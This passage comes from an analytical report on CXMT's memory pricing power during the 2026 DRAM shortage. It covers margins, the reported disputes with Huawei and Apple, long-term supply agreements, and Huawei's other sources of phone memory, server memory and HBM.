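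CXMT told investors that prices could not keep rising steeply. Its listing announcement warns that expensive memory may reduce demand for phones and computers, and that CXMT could lose money again if new factories open faster than demand grows.

### Gross margins and the Lerner index

A gross margin of almost 90% looks like the mark of a company that can charge whatever it wants. Economists have a related measure of market power, the Lerner index, named after the economist Abba Lerner:

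*L* = (*P* − *MC*) / *P*

*P* is the price and *MC* is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. When many competing sellers have spare capacity, they push the price down to marginal cost and the index is zero. The more a seller can charge above that cost, the closer the index comes to one. When a monopolist charges its most profitable price, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. If a 1% price increase would reduce its sales by 2%, the index is one half.

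Gross margin resembles the Lerner index but uses the average cost of production instead of the marginal cost. Manufacturing overheads, which include depreciation of factories and machines, make up over 93% of CXMT's production costs, and much of that doesn't change when CXMT makes one more chip. If marginal cost excludes these fixed costs, CXMT's Lerner index would be even higher than its gross margin.

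CXMT was already using 94.63% of its capacity in the first half of 2025, before the worst of the shortage. With so little spare capacity, it would have to take a module from another customer to sell one more to Huawei. The real cost of that sale is the price the other customer would have paid.

In the invented example from earlier, the seller could instead sell the module elsewhere for $300 in a glut or $1,200 in a shortage. Suppose the module costs $130 to make in every case.

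| Invented case | Price | Gross margin | Lerner index, using the seller's alternative as the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glut | $325 | 60% | 8% |
| Shortage | $1,300 | 90% | 8% |
| Shortage, buyer shut out by other makers | $1,450 | 91% | 17% |

The shortage raises the gross margin from 60% to 90% but doesn't increase the seller's pricing power over this buyer. When other makers then stop selling to the buyer, the gross margin rises by only one percentage point, while the Lerner index doubles. We can't work out the index for CXMT and Huawei from CXMT's accounts, because they don't show what Huawei paid or what CXMT could have got for the same memory from another buyer.

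CXMT's history fits this reading. Its gross margin, excluding the effects of inventory write-downs, was −112.71% in 2023, when memory was plentiful. CXMT has since improved its manufacturing and products, but those improvements alone could not have raised its margin from that level to nearly 90% in three years.

Other memory makers had similar margins. TrendForce compared CXMT's 87.59% for the second quarter with 83.2% for SK Hynix in the same period and 84.9% for Micron in its third fiscal quarter, on an adjusted basis. CXMT's margin was a few points higher, but that does not necessarily mean it had more power over its customers. It sells very little HBM, which was less profitable than conventional DRAM at the time. TrendForce also found that several American data-centre companies had signed multi-year agreements that limited how far memory makers could raise their prices.

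### The comparison with Samsung's price

The most specific evidence of unusual pricing comes from two people who told Reuters that "in recent weeks" CXMT had charged more for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module than Samsung's price of roughly $1,240 for a comparable one. They would not disclose CXMT's price.

Converting Samsung's price to a price per gigabit allows a comparison with the market average. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the module has 512 gigabits of usable memory, at $2.42 per gigabit. But server modules also carry extra memory chips for detecting and correcting errors. A common DDR5 design stores 80 bits for every 64 bits of data, and another stores 72.

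| What is counted | Gigabits | Samsung's price per gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory only | 512 | $2.42 |
| With error correction, 72 bits per 64 | 576 | $2.15 |
| With error correction, 80 bits per 64 | 640 | $1.94 |

With the common design, Samsung's price of $1,240 was almost the same per gigabit as Counterpoint's third-quarter average of $1.90. The average is only a rough benchmark, since it also covers phone memory and HBM, and a module's price includes its circuit board, supporting chips and assembly. Still, the comparison suggests that $1,240 was an ordinary price in the summer of 2026. At a hypothetical $1,300, a CXMT module would have cost about $2.03 per gigabit, also not far from the average.

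Samsung's price may even have been below the market price. In February 2026 CFM put the contract price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module at $820 to $950. The increase TrendForce forecast for the second quarter would bring that to about $1,300 to $1,550, above Samsung's $1,240. Counterpoint's figures for this kind of module imply a slower rise of a little over 40% between the first and third quarters, to roughly $1,170 to $1,360. If the first projection is closer, CXMT could have charged more than Samsung and still been at or below the general market price. Samsung's price might have been lower because, for instance, it came from a contract signed some weeks earlier.

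Memory with CXMT chips sells in shops for nearly the same price as memory with its rivals' chips. Notebookcheck's *CXMT’s “budget” DDR5 RAM is now pricier than Samsung’s* found a 64-gigabyte server module with CXMT chips on sale for 18,999 yuan. A module of the same capacity and speed with Samsung or SK Hynix chips cost 18,595 yuan, about 2% less, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese CXMT DRAM doesn't look like the budget savior many were expecting*. Both prices are more than twice the contract price Reuters reported for Samsung, and module makers and retailers help set them, so they are weak evidence of what CXMT charges large buyers. Module makers at the Computex trade show in Taipei also told Mujtaba, the writer of *CXMT’s ‘Cheap’ DDR5 Is a Myth, Memory Vendors Tell us at Computex*, that CXMT's DDR5 was in the same price range as its rivals'.

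It is fairly clear that CXMT had stopped selling at a discount. Whether it could charge significantly more than Samsung is much less certain, because that depends on two people and a gap of unknown size.

Reuters does not identify the buyers who paid the higher price. Notebookcheck combines two claims, writing that CXMT raised its module price above Samsung's and "held firm" when Huawei asked for a discount. Reuters reported them separately and did not say that Huawei was buying 64-gigabyte server modules.

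### How much an average can hide

CXMT's average price does not show whether it treats all its customers equally or charges some far more than others. By the summer, some buyers in the wider market were also paying far more than others. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that server memory prices would rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter, with the increase falling mainly on customers without long-term agreements and on extra memory that other customers bought outside theirs. A buyer without an agreement could therefore face a much larger increase than the forecast, even if its supplier was not singling it out.

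The less of CXMT's output Huawei bought, the more CXMT could have raised Huawei's price without the increase being visible in its average price. That average rose by about 67% at most in the second quarter. Suppose every other customer's price rose by 58%, the bottom of TrendForce's range. If Huawei was taking 60% of CXMT's output, as WinFuture reported, its price could have risen by no more than about 73% without pushing the average increase above 67%. If Huawei was taking 10%, its price could have risen by almost 150% with the same average increase.

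## What other customers of CXMT were offered

If CXMT was unusually hard on Huawei, its other large customers should have got better terms. Nobody has published what those customers pay, so prices can't be compared directly. Journalists have reported two large supply agreements, with the internet companies Tencent and ByteDance, and an attempt by Apple to negotiate a lower price. CXMT reportedly turned Apple down too, which suggests it could refuse a discount without special leverage over the customer.

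### The Tencent and ByteDance agreements

In June 2026 CXMT agreed to supply Tencent with more than 20 billion yuan ($2.94 billion) of server DRAM, according to three people cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT wins $3 billion memory supply deal with Tencent, sources say* (2026). Two of them said the agreement ran for up to three years, and the third said up to five. It was unclear whether the agreement included HBM. In July CXMT signed a five-year agreement worth more than $7 billion with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to three people cited by Reuters.

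Neither Tencent nor ByteDance responded to Reuters's questions. The Next Web's *China's CXMT wins a reported $3bn memory deal with Tencent* (2026) points out that the value of the Tencent deal comes from unnamed people, not a filing. Liu (2026), in *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO*, provides some separate support for the business relationship, citing a person in the server memory supply chain who said CXMT had begun taking orders from Tencent and ByteDance for its advanced DDR5 after they finished testing it.

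The two agreements are small compared with CXMT's sales. Spread evenly over their terms, they come to between 13 and 16 billion yuan a year, depending on how long the Tencent agreement lasts. CXMT took in 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate they would provide about 3% of its revenue. Their share would grow if memory prices fell but the agreements kept their value. Still, CXMT could have given both companies generous discounts with very little effect on its average price.

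The totals don't show whether it did, because nobody has reported the quantity. Tencent's $2.94 billion would buy about 2.4 million 64-gigabyte modules at $1,240 each, the Samsung price that Reuters reported, or twice as many at an average of $620 over the life of the agreement.

### How a long-term agreement sets the price

A long-term agreement reserves a quantity of memory for the buyer, but it can treat the price in several ways. The two sides can fix the price in advance, or they can let it follow the market. They can also agree on a price band, which lets the price follow the market only between a floor and a cap. If *m* is the market price, *f* the floor and *c* the cap, the buyer pays

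*p* = min(*c*, max(*f*, *m*))

The table compares two such agreements, using the invented glut and shortage prices from earlier and a band of $500 to $1,100.

| Market price of a module | Agreement that only reserves a quantity | Agreement with a price band |
|---|---|---|
| $1,300 (shortage) | $1,300 | $1,100 |
| $800 | $800 | $800 |
| $325 (glut) | $325 | $500 |

Both buyers had locked in their supply, but in the shortage one of them pays $200 more per module than the other.

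The buyer mainly gains certainty that it will get the memory, and a price cap protects it from the worst increases. The seller gains a customer that has to keep buying after new factories open, and a price floor protects it if the market collapses. This matters to CXMT, which was selling chips for less than they cost to make as recently as 2024. A large order from Tencent shortly before the share offering also helped show investors that a demanding customer trusted CXMT's server memory.

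Buyers sometimes pay part of the price in advance, which gives the seller money for new factories. Prepayment makes an agreement slightly more expensive than its stated price. If a buyer pays $220 of a $1,100 price a year early and could have earned 5% on that money, each module effectively costs $11 more.

Reuters's article on Tencent cited the investment bank UBS, which found that price bands and prepayments were becoming common across the industry. Some large cloud companies were committing more than half of their purchases for three to five years. UBS was describing the market in general, and the Tencent and ByteDance agreements may not include price bands or prepayments.

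A buyer whose price has reached the cap of its price band doesn't need to ask for relief from further increases. So if Huawei had a long-term agreement and its price still rose for months, either the agreement had no cap, the price was still below the cap, or Huawei was disputing the price of memory it bought beyond the agreed quantity.

### Apple's price talks

Apple is a good comparison because it has usually won negotiations over memory prices. *AI memory boom rewrites chip pricing power* (Liang, 2026) describes how Apple used the size of its orders for more than a decade to push down the cost of memory. Apple already buys from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and US sanctions don't cut it off from any of them. By early July it was also negotiating with CXMT and YMTC, initially for products sold in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *애플, 中 메모리 2곳과 공급 협상⋯AI發 메모리난에 공급망 다변화 검토*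 (황, 2026).

On 5 August the Korean outlet Digital Daily reported that CXMT had refused to give Apple a lower price and insisted on charging at least as much as Samsung and SK Hynix, and possibly more. This account comes from *长鑫拒绝苹果压价*, a summary by the Chinese financial news service 中新经纬 (2026) that does not identify Digital Daily's sources.

The later versions share dozens of nearly identical words and seem to go back to this one article. The financial site 华尔街见闻 reprinted 中新经纬's summary. The newspaper China Fund News credited only "foreign media" and added that the talks concerned LPDDR5X, and *长鑫拒绝苹果压价* (每日经济新闻, 2026) repeated its version. TechNode's *Apple’s Talks with China’s CXMT Hit a Price Hurdle* (2026) linked to the Chinese site ITHome. *Apple's CXMT play reportedly backfires on DUV limits* (Hsiao, 2026) credited the South Korean and Chinese trade press, and MacRumors' *Apple's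 Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026) then credited Hsiao's outlet, DIGITIMES.

By 7 August the story had returned to South Korea. *中 CXMT, 애플 가격 인하 요구 거부…삼성·SK하이닉스 반사이익 되나* (권, 2026) attributed it to China Fund News and other foreign media, so a Korean reader could easily have mistaken it for Chinese confirmation of Digital Daily's report.

The outlets also disagree about whether the talks ended. 권 wrote that they had collapsed over price, while TechNode wrote only that they had hit a hurdle. On 10 August, 김 (2026), in *삼성·SK하이닉스도 모자랐나···애플, 中 CXMT 메모리까지 검토*, still described Apple as testing CXMT's memory and negotiating, so the refusal may have been CXMT's position at one stage of a longer negotiation. A month later, CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, declined to discuss particular customers when investors asked about Apple, according to Dow Jones' *CXMT Highlights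 Smartphone, AI Advances as Market Share Climbs*.

If the report is right, the shortage is a good explanation for what happened. Apple had little reason to pay CXMT more than Samsung charged, as long as Samsung could supply enough, and CXMT had little reason to accept less than its Chinese customers were paying. If those customers were already paying about Samsung's price, Apple and CXMT had almost no room to negotiate on price. Apple might still have paid extra for memory it could not get elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, describing "very significant constraints" on supply in late July.

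권 also attributes the refusal to CXMT's high production costs. US export controls keep CXMT from using the most advanced lithography machines, and a Morningstar analyst estimated that it therefore needs about 30% more wafers than its rivals for the same output. 권 concludes that CXMT would find it hard to undercut those rivals. But CXMT's production costs were only 10% to 13% of its revenue at the time, so it could have halved its prices and still had a gross margin of around 75%. The need for extra wafers affects CXMT more by leaving it with fewer chips to sell than by raising its costs.

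Apple's experience makes Huawei's look less unusual, but the two cases differ. Apple would have been a new foreign customer, and it was still lobbying Washington for assurances that it could buy from CXMT. Huawei is a Chinese company with political influence at home, so CXMT would normally have had more reason to keep it happy. CXMT also doesn't seem to have sold Apple anything, so the refusal shows that CXMT could do without Apple's business, but not that it could raise a customer's price and keep the sale.

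### The reported Huawei and Xiaomi contracts

Digital Daily attributed the refusal to long-term contracts that Huawei, Xiaomi and other Chinese companies had already used to lock in CXMT's capacity. The 快科技 article of 6 August made the same claim about Huawei in similar terms, and may be another retelling. None of these articles gives the length, quantity, product or price of a Huawei contract.

Some versions make a weaker claim. TechNode refers to "orders" from Huawei and Xiaomi, which could mean ordinary quarterly purchases. 권 writes that demand from Huawei, Xiaomi and Alibaba was continuing, and that observers believed CXMT had already committed much of its 2027 production under contract, which doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei had a contract.

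Other sources offer little support for the claim. Reuters reported CXMT's agreements with Tencent and ByteDance but none with Huawei. Wccftech relayed a DIGITIMES report that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, an older generation of HBM. Customers test samples before deciding whether to order, so the samples are evidence of cooperation but not of a supply contract.

Huawei and Xiaomi also can't have locked in all of CXMT's capacity, because CXMT was still signing up other customers. It made the ByteDance agreement in July, and PC brands were rushing to place orders that month. *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) cites people in the PC supply chain who said CXMT's shipments were booked through the end of 2027. It is more plausible that many customers had each reserved part of its output.

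A Huawei contract would not contradict the Reuters account, since it could have left the price free to rise. But the two reports suggest different degrees of weakness in Huawei's bargaining position. Reuters reported that Huawei asked for relief and got nothing, while Digital Daily reported that Huawei's orders were valuable enough to let CXMT turn Apple away. Such a customer should have had some influence over its price, unless CXMT had plenty of others waiting to take its place.

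A contract could even have weakened Huawei in the price dispute. If Huawei had promised to buy a fixed quantity at whatever the market price turned out to be, it could not have threatened to buy less when the price rose. That commitment would then explain part of Huawei's weakness, and sanctions might have little to do with it. The timing is also uncertain. 快科技 wrote that the contracts had long been in place, but if Huawei signed after its demand failed, the contract may have ended the dispute.

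A long-term contract would not make Huawei unusual among memory buyers. *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT* (Li, 2026) reported in October that Samsung was likely to enter 2027 with about 80% of its planned memory output under such contracts. When contracts cover that much supply, buyers without them bear most of any shortage. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units, customers want 105, and contracts reserve 80. The buyers without contracts want 25 units but can get only 20, so a shortage of about 5% across the market becomes 20% for them. Whether Huawei had a contract could therefore affect its supply more than CXMT's attitude toward the company.

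### Differences between the customers

The reported deals involve different products. Tencent was buying server memory and Apple was negotiating over phone memory, while the Huawei dispute could have been about either. Even if the prices became public, a five-year agreement for server modules would be a poor benchmark for a quarterly purchase of phone memory.

These are also the cases that somebody chose to tell journalists about. A multibillion-dollar order is good publicity before a share offering, and a refusal is news when the customer is as famous as Apple or Huawei. If CXMT gave a smaller phone maker a discount, both sides would have reason to keep it secret. The lack of reported discounts is therefore weak evidence that CXMT gave none.

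CXMT's prices may have varied between customers. Liu cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT's average prices in early July were within 5% to 10% of those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. If CXMT's average was slightly below theirs, while some customers paid more than Samsung's price for server modules, CXMT must have charged less than its rivals on other sales. But the difference could be between products, with every customer paying the same price for the same chip.

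CXMT announced on 29 August that it had begun mass production of LPDDR6, and that the memory would first appear in the 18 Fold, a phone made by Huawei's competitor Xiaomi, according to China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026). CXMT may have been favouring Xiaomi, but the reason could also be technical. A phone can use LPDDR6 only if its processor supports it, and Xiaomi had designed one that did, the Xring O3. There is no report that Huawei asked for the new memory and had to wait.

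According to a late-July headline on 华尔街见闻, SK Hynix would also send its own first LPDDR6 to Xiaomi for a flagship phone. Lenovo, another CXMT customer, had signed long-term agreements with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to an earlier headline on the site. Both companies could shift some of their orders if CXMT charged too much. If Huawei could not, it would be in a weaker position than either of them, even if CXMT quoted all three the same price.

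## Where else Huawei can get memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron need a US licence to sell memory to Huawei. Without one, Huawei has to rely on CXMT, a few smaller Chinese makers, and foreign chips from old stock or middlemen. These alternatives are weakest for HBM.

### US limits on sales to Huawei

In 2019 the first Trump administration effectively barred US companies from supplying Huawei with electronic components. In 2020 it extended the ban to foreign companies, according to Nikkei Asia's *Huawei boosts ratio of Chinese parts in new smartphones to 60%*. The 2020 rule covers chips they make with US technology or equipment. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment in their factories.

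The December 2024 HBM controls apply to every Chinese buyer. They cover the older HBM2E generation and everything more advanced, as Wang and colleagues explain.

Unlike Huawei, Xiaomi can buy Korean phone memory, but neither Huawei nor a rival such as the AI chip designer Cambricon can legally buy advanced Korean HBM. If CXMT has pricing power over Huawei that it lacks over its other customers, it is more likely to be in phone and server memory than in HBM.

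### Phone memory

The best evidence of what Huawei puts in its phones comes from teardowns, in which engineers take a phone apart and identify the chips from their markings or by examining the silicon. TechInsights did this for the Pura 70 Ultra, and TechCentral reported what the teardown firms iFixit and TechSearch found in the Pura 70 Pro. Nikkei and the Japanese specialist Fomalhaut took apart two later phones, and TechInsights' *Huawei Pura 80 Teardown* covers the base model of the 2025 Pura series.

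| Phone | Released | Maker of the DRAM | Who opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pura 70 Ultra | 2024 | Samsung | TechInsights |
| Pura 70 Pro | 2024 | SK Hynix | iFixit and TechSearch |
| Mate 70 Pro and Pura 80 Pro | 2024 and 2025 | CXMT | Nikkei and Fomalhaut |
| Pura 80 | June 2025 | A Chinese supplier, not named | TechInsights |

The unnamed supplier is almost certainly CXMT, the only known Chinese mass producer of DRAM at the time.

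The Samsung chip can't have come from stock that Huawei built up before the 2020 rule. It matches a part that TechInsights first found in a Samsung phone from February 2023, and LPDDR5X was not yet on the market in 2020. Someone, possibly a middleman, therefore supplied Huawei with Korean DRAM after the ban.

Korean chips were still reaching Huawei in 2025. The base Pura 80 combined Chinese DRAM with South Korean flash memory, and the Pura X, a phone from March 2025, had flash from SK Hynix, according to Electronics360's *TechInsights teardown Huawei Pura X*. Electronics360 also lists SK Hynix memory in the folding Mate XT Ultimate Edition, but does not specify whether it is DRAM or flash.

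Huawei may thus have switched to CXMT partly by choice. TechInsights mentions political pressure from the Chinese government as well as US restrictions, and Nikkei found that Chinese parts made up 57% of the value of components in a Huawei phone in 2024, up from 32% in a comparable phone in 2023. Huawei may have given up the other sources it had in 2024 because CXMT's memory was good enough and politically safer.

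All these phones came out before the price rises of 2026, so the teardowns don't show what Huawei could buy when it asked CXMT for relief. By then, a middleman with Korean DRAM had plenty of other customers, and Huawei needs a lot of memory. It sells tens of millions of phones, according to the research group Epoch AI. If it sold 50 million a year with 12 gigabytes each, it would need 600 million gigabytes a year.

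CXMT's third-quarter revenue of about $17.8 billion, at the market's average price of $15.20 per gigabyte, implies sales of roughly 1.2 billion gigabytes in the quarter, or 4.7 billion a year. Huawei's phones would take about 13% of that, which is a lot to buy through middlemen. If Huawei's total share of CXMT's output is 60%, as WinFuture reported, servers and accelerators would have to account for the difference.

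YMTC may become a second Chinese source of memory for Huawei, although its samples were no help to Huawei in mid-2026. It has sent out samples of LPDDR and reportedly plans to use about half of a new plant for DRAM, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). YMTC is already on the Entity List, so it has less to lose by supplying Huawei.

### Server memory

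No public teardown of a recent Huawei server seems to exist, so any account of its memory suppliers is inference. CXMT makes DDR5 chips of 16 and 24 gigabits, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also make 32-gigabit chips, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production*.

The difference matters mainly for the largest modules. A common server module has 32 chips for data, plus some for error correction. It holds 64 gigabytes with 16-gigabit chips, 96 with 24-gigabit chips, and 128 with 32-gigabit chips. Huawei can fill most servers with CXMT's memory, but it would need foreign chips or a more complicated module to put 128 gigabytes in one slot.

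Server modules are easier to obtain indirectly than HBM. They follow a common standard, so a module bought through a broker will work in a Huawei server, whereas a buyer of HBM has to attach each stack to a processor in a specialised packaging plant. Huawei therefore probably has another source of DDR5, but it costs more than the contract price and may not provide enough modules.

### How HBM is made

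To make HBM, a manufacturer etches holes through DRAM chips and fills them with copper to carry signals and power between the layers. It grinds the wafer to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper, while a temporary carrier holds it flat. It then cuts out the chips, stacks eight or twelve of them and bonds them together. A piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires connects the stack to the processor.

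Thin chips warp and crack, heat stresses the stack, and one bad bond can ruin every layer. Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that only 35% of the DRAM chips CXMT made for eight-layer HBM3 worked, and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly. The combined yield would be about 25%, or about 30 working stacks from 1,000 DRAM chips.

Adding layers lowers the yield further. If every layer has the same chance of failing, a 70% success rate for eight layers means each one succeeds about 95.6% of the time (0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70). Twelve layers would then all succeed 59% of the time, for an overall yield of about 20%. Wang and colleagues think the problems become more severe in taller stacks, so the real yield could be lower.

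These yields are analysts' estimates. CXMT has not published its own.

### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei announced in September 2025 that the Ascend 950DT would use its own HBM, called HiZQ 2.0, with 144 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. It planned to launch the accelerator in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. The cheaper Ascend 950PR uses another Huawei memory, HiBL 1.0. TrendForce describes the 950PR as designed for processing prompts to AI models, and the 950DT for training models and for generating answers, which needs more bandwidth.

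Huawei's brand name doesn't show who made the chips, and *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that Huawei has not disclosed where or how it gets either memory manufactured. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still described Huawei as shipping its own HBM without a named source.

Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT has room for four HBM stacks, so each would have to deliver 1 terabyte a second. Standard HBM3 reaches about 0.8 and HBM3E about 1.2. HiZQ 2.0 could therefore be HBM3E running below its full speed, or a non-standard design. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to produce a custom HBM that departs from the industry standard to gain bandwidth.

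HiBL 1.0 may not be HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR because the 950PR has only half the bandwidth of the older Ascend 910C, and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR also launched with less memory than Huawei had announced, 112 gigabytes instead of 128, and a card built around it reached 1.4 terabytes a second instead of 1.6, according to TrendForce. Both figures are exactly one-eighth lower, as they would be if Huawei had left out or switched off one of eight equal memory units.

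Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026:

| Accelerator | Units | Likely memory | Evidence for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | LPDDR or something similar, possibly from CXMT | Inference from specifications and a purported photograph |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from a stockpile and smuggling | A teardown found Samsung and SK Hynix HBM in this model; the quantity is an estimate |
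| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | A model based on estimated factory capacity |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | A model that Epoch AI calls highly speculative |

If CXMT does supply the memory for the 950PR, Huawei depends on it for half of these accelerators, even without buying any HBM from it. But at 112 gigabytes each, 750,000 units need 84 million gigabytes, which is only about 2% of CXMT's annual output.

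Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls. Samsung had been China's largest supplier, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stockpile went to Huawei and that it will run out during 2026. Most of it is HBM2E, which suits the 910C but doesn't have the capacity or speed for the 950DT.

New foreign HBM still reaches China. Wang and colleagues describe how intermediaries abroad build it into partly finished systems that can legally enter China, where someone removes the memory and attaches it to a Chinese processor. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that grey-market HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay. This foreign memory is Huawei's main alternative for the newest Ascend if CXMT won't sell to it.

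### CXMT's progress on HBM

Han and Li reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT's HBM3 samples had reached Huawei by October 2025. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues still described CXMT as struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E.

CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by early September 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were reportedly testing it, and CXMT planned a large increase in output in 2027. On 30 October, 陳 (2026), in *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼*, reported that CXMT planned to begin mass production within two months. 陳 also put CXMT's current "capacity" at 20% to 30%. A yield of 20% to 30% would make more sense and match the June estimate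 of 25%, but the article doesn't use that word. On 25 November Downing wrote that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

This raises doubts about Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an accelerator, so wafers that CXMT starts in December will end up in Ascend processors around May 2027. Unless CXMT was already producing much HBM3 earlier in 2026, Huawei must have made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimates or used more smuggled memory.

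Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved on to HBM4, so CXMT will still be a generation behind when it mass-produces HBM3E. It is even further behind in quantity. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT had 1% of the world's HBM wafer capacity in 2025 and will have 12% in 2028. They expect it to use about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. Borecraft puts the figure at about 60,000, but the lower estimate fits better with CXMT's accounts, which show almost no revenue from HBM.

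CXMT has had little financial reason to hurry into HBM, which its prospectus doesn't mention. HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so the 144 gigabytes in one Ascend 950DT displace 432 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, worth about $6,600 at the third-quarter average price. If Huawei paid less than that, CXMT would earn more from ordinary DRAM, even before counting the cost of stacking.

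Huawei will also have to compete for this memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers order more. This market barely exists yet, but the tests by Cambricon and T-Head suggest that CXMT will have other customers. CXMT's leverage over Huawei in HBM would then come from a shortage that affects all of these buyers.

### Chinese memory makers with ties to Huawei

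Huawei has a reason to support other memory makers, and journalists have linked it to several. The best known is SwaySure, registered in Shenzhen in March 2022. In 2025, DIGITIMES relayed South Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven chip companies with 11 factories, and named SwaySure as part of Huawei's network in Shenzhen. Huawei has denied operating such a network.

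Reports in July 2026 described a Huawei and SwaySure factory in Shenzhen with a capacity of 140,000 wafers of DRAM a month. tbreak traced the details to a single account on X. The many articles that followed, including TechRadar's *Leaving Apple Intel and Nvidia in the dust* and it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure*, don't independently confirm them. The plan may be real, since SwaySure appears to have a working production line already. That detail comes from public records, according to the XDA Developers article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?*. But the rumour is a weak basis for explaining why CXMT would have wanted Huawei's partners out of its research zone in June.

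Even if the plant opened as described, it would be a poor substitute for CXMT. It would reportedly begin with a 28-nanometre process, while CXMT's HBM3 samples came from a 16-nanometre one. If these figures were the real circuit dimensions, each bit would take up about three times as much of the wafer ((28/16)² ≈ 3.1), and the plant's 140,000 wafers would hold as much memory as about 46,000 of CXMT's, or 13% of CXMT's expected monthly capacity. This is a rough estimate, because process names are only loosely related to actual dimensions. tbreak also cites an earlier account of a SwaySure factory for memory in cars, consumer electronics and wearable devices, but that memory would not replace the LPDDR5X in a Huawei phone or the HBM in an Ascend.

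XMC, part of YMTC's group, is closer to making the HBM that Huawei needs. Wccftech's *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* reports that Huawei was working on HBM with XMC and two Chinese packaging companies, and that XMC had disclosed a facility for 3,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. Under those assumptions, CXMT would still provide about 88% of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM (0.75 ÷ 0.85).

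Fujian Jinhua, to which Huawei allegedly passed CXMT's test data, belonged to an earlier Huawei-led alliance. The alliance aimed to mass-produce HBM2, a still older generation, by about 2026, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Plans In-House HBM Production For Next-Gen AI Products Targeted At China*. There is no sign that Jinhua now supplies HBM in quantity. Epoch AI expects XMC, Jinhua and SwaySure to have significant HBM capacity by 2030. That may help Huawei in later negotiations, but it did not help in the summer of 2026.

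### Huawei as a competitor

Huawei is designing memory that could compete with CXMT's. Both companies will present research at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip design conference, in San Francisco in February 2027. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* describes their papers.

Huawei's paper is about a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines and built-in memory controllers, the circuits that direct the flow of data. HBM3 has 1,024 data lines and HBM4 has 2,048. With more lines, each one can run more slowly. To deliver 1 terabyte a second, a stack with 4,096 lines needs about 2 gigabits a second on each line, while HBM3 needs about 8. Such a design would suit a company that can't get the fastest DRAM.

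Huawei's design bonds five whole wafers together, copper to copper, before they are cut into chips. This allows many more connections than ordinary HBM, in which small solder bumps join the layers, but the manufacturer can't discard bad chips before stacking. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 59% of the five-layer stacks will be free of defects (0.9⁵). Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM chips work. At that rate, almost no stacks would be free of defects, so Huawei would need a much better process or some way to work around the faults.

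CXMT will present a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip, the size its larger rivals already sell. The chip uses vertical transistors to fit more memory into the same area, and is made by bonding whole wafers with copper. YMTC uses a similar technique for flash memory, so the bonding in Huawei's paper doesn't show which company would make Huawei's HBM. CXMT also has a paper on LPDDR6. The leading memory makers are still far ahead. The HBM4E in Samsung's paper runs at 17 gigabits a second per line, so with HBM4's 2,048 lines, one stack would deliver about 4.4 terabytes a second, more than all the memory in an Ascend 950DT combined.

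These are research results, and Huawei still needs a company to make the DRAM wafers. If CXMT makes them, Huawei's design work would change the bargaining between the two companies, but Huawei would still depend on CXMT. No one else could use memory stacks designed for Ascend, so once CXMT had made them, it could get almost nothing for them elsewhere. Huawei couldn't quickly replace CXMT with a maker of standard HBM. Because either company could do the other a lot of harm by walking away, both would have reason to agree on a price before production starts.

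If another company makes the wafers, Huawei competes with CXMT's most advanced business. CXMT may already be planning for that. A supplier that expects to lose a customer in a few years has less reason to give it a discount now. Huawei's efforts to become independent could therefore have raised the price it paid in 2026, although no source has reported that they did.

### CXMT's need for Chinese-made tools

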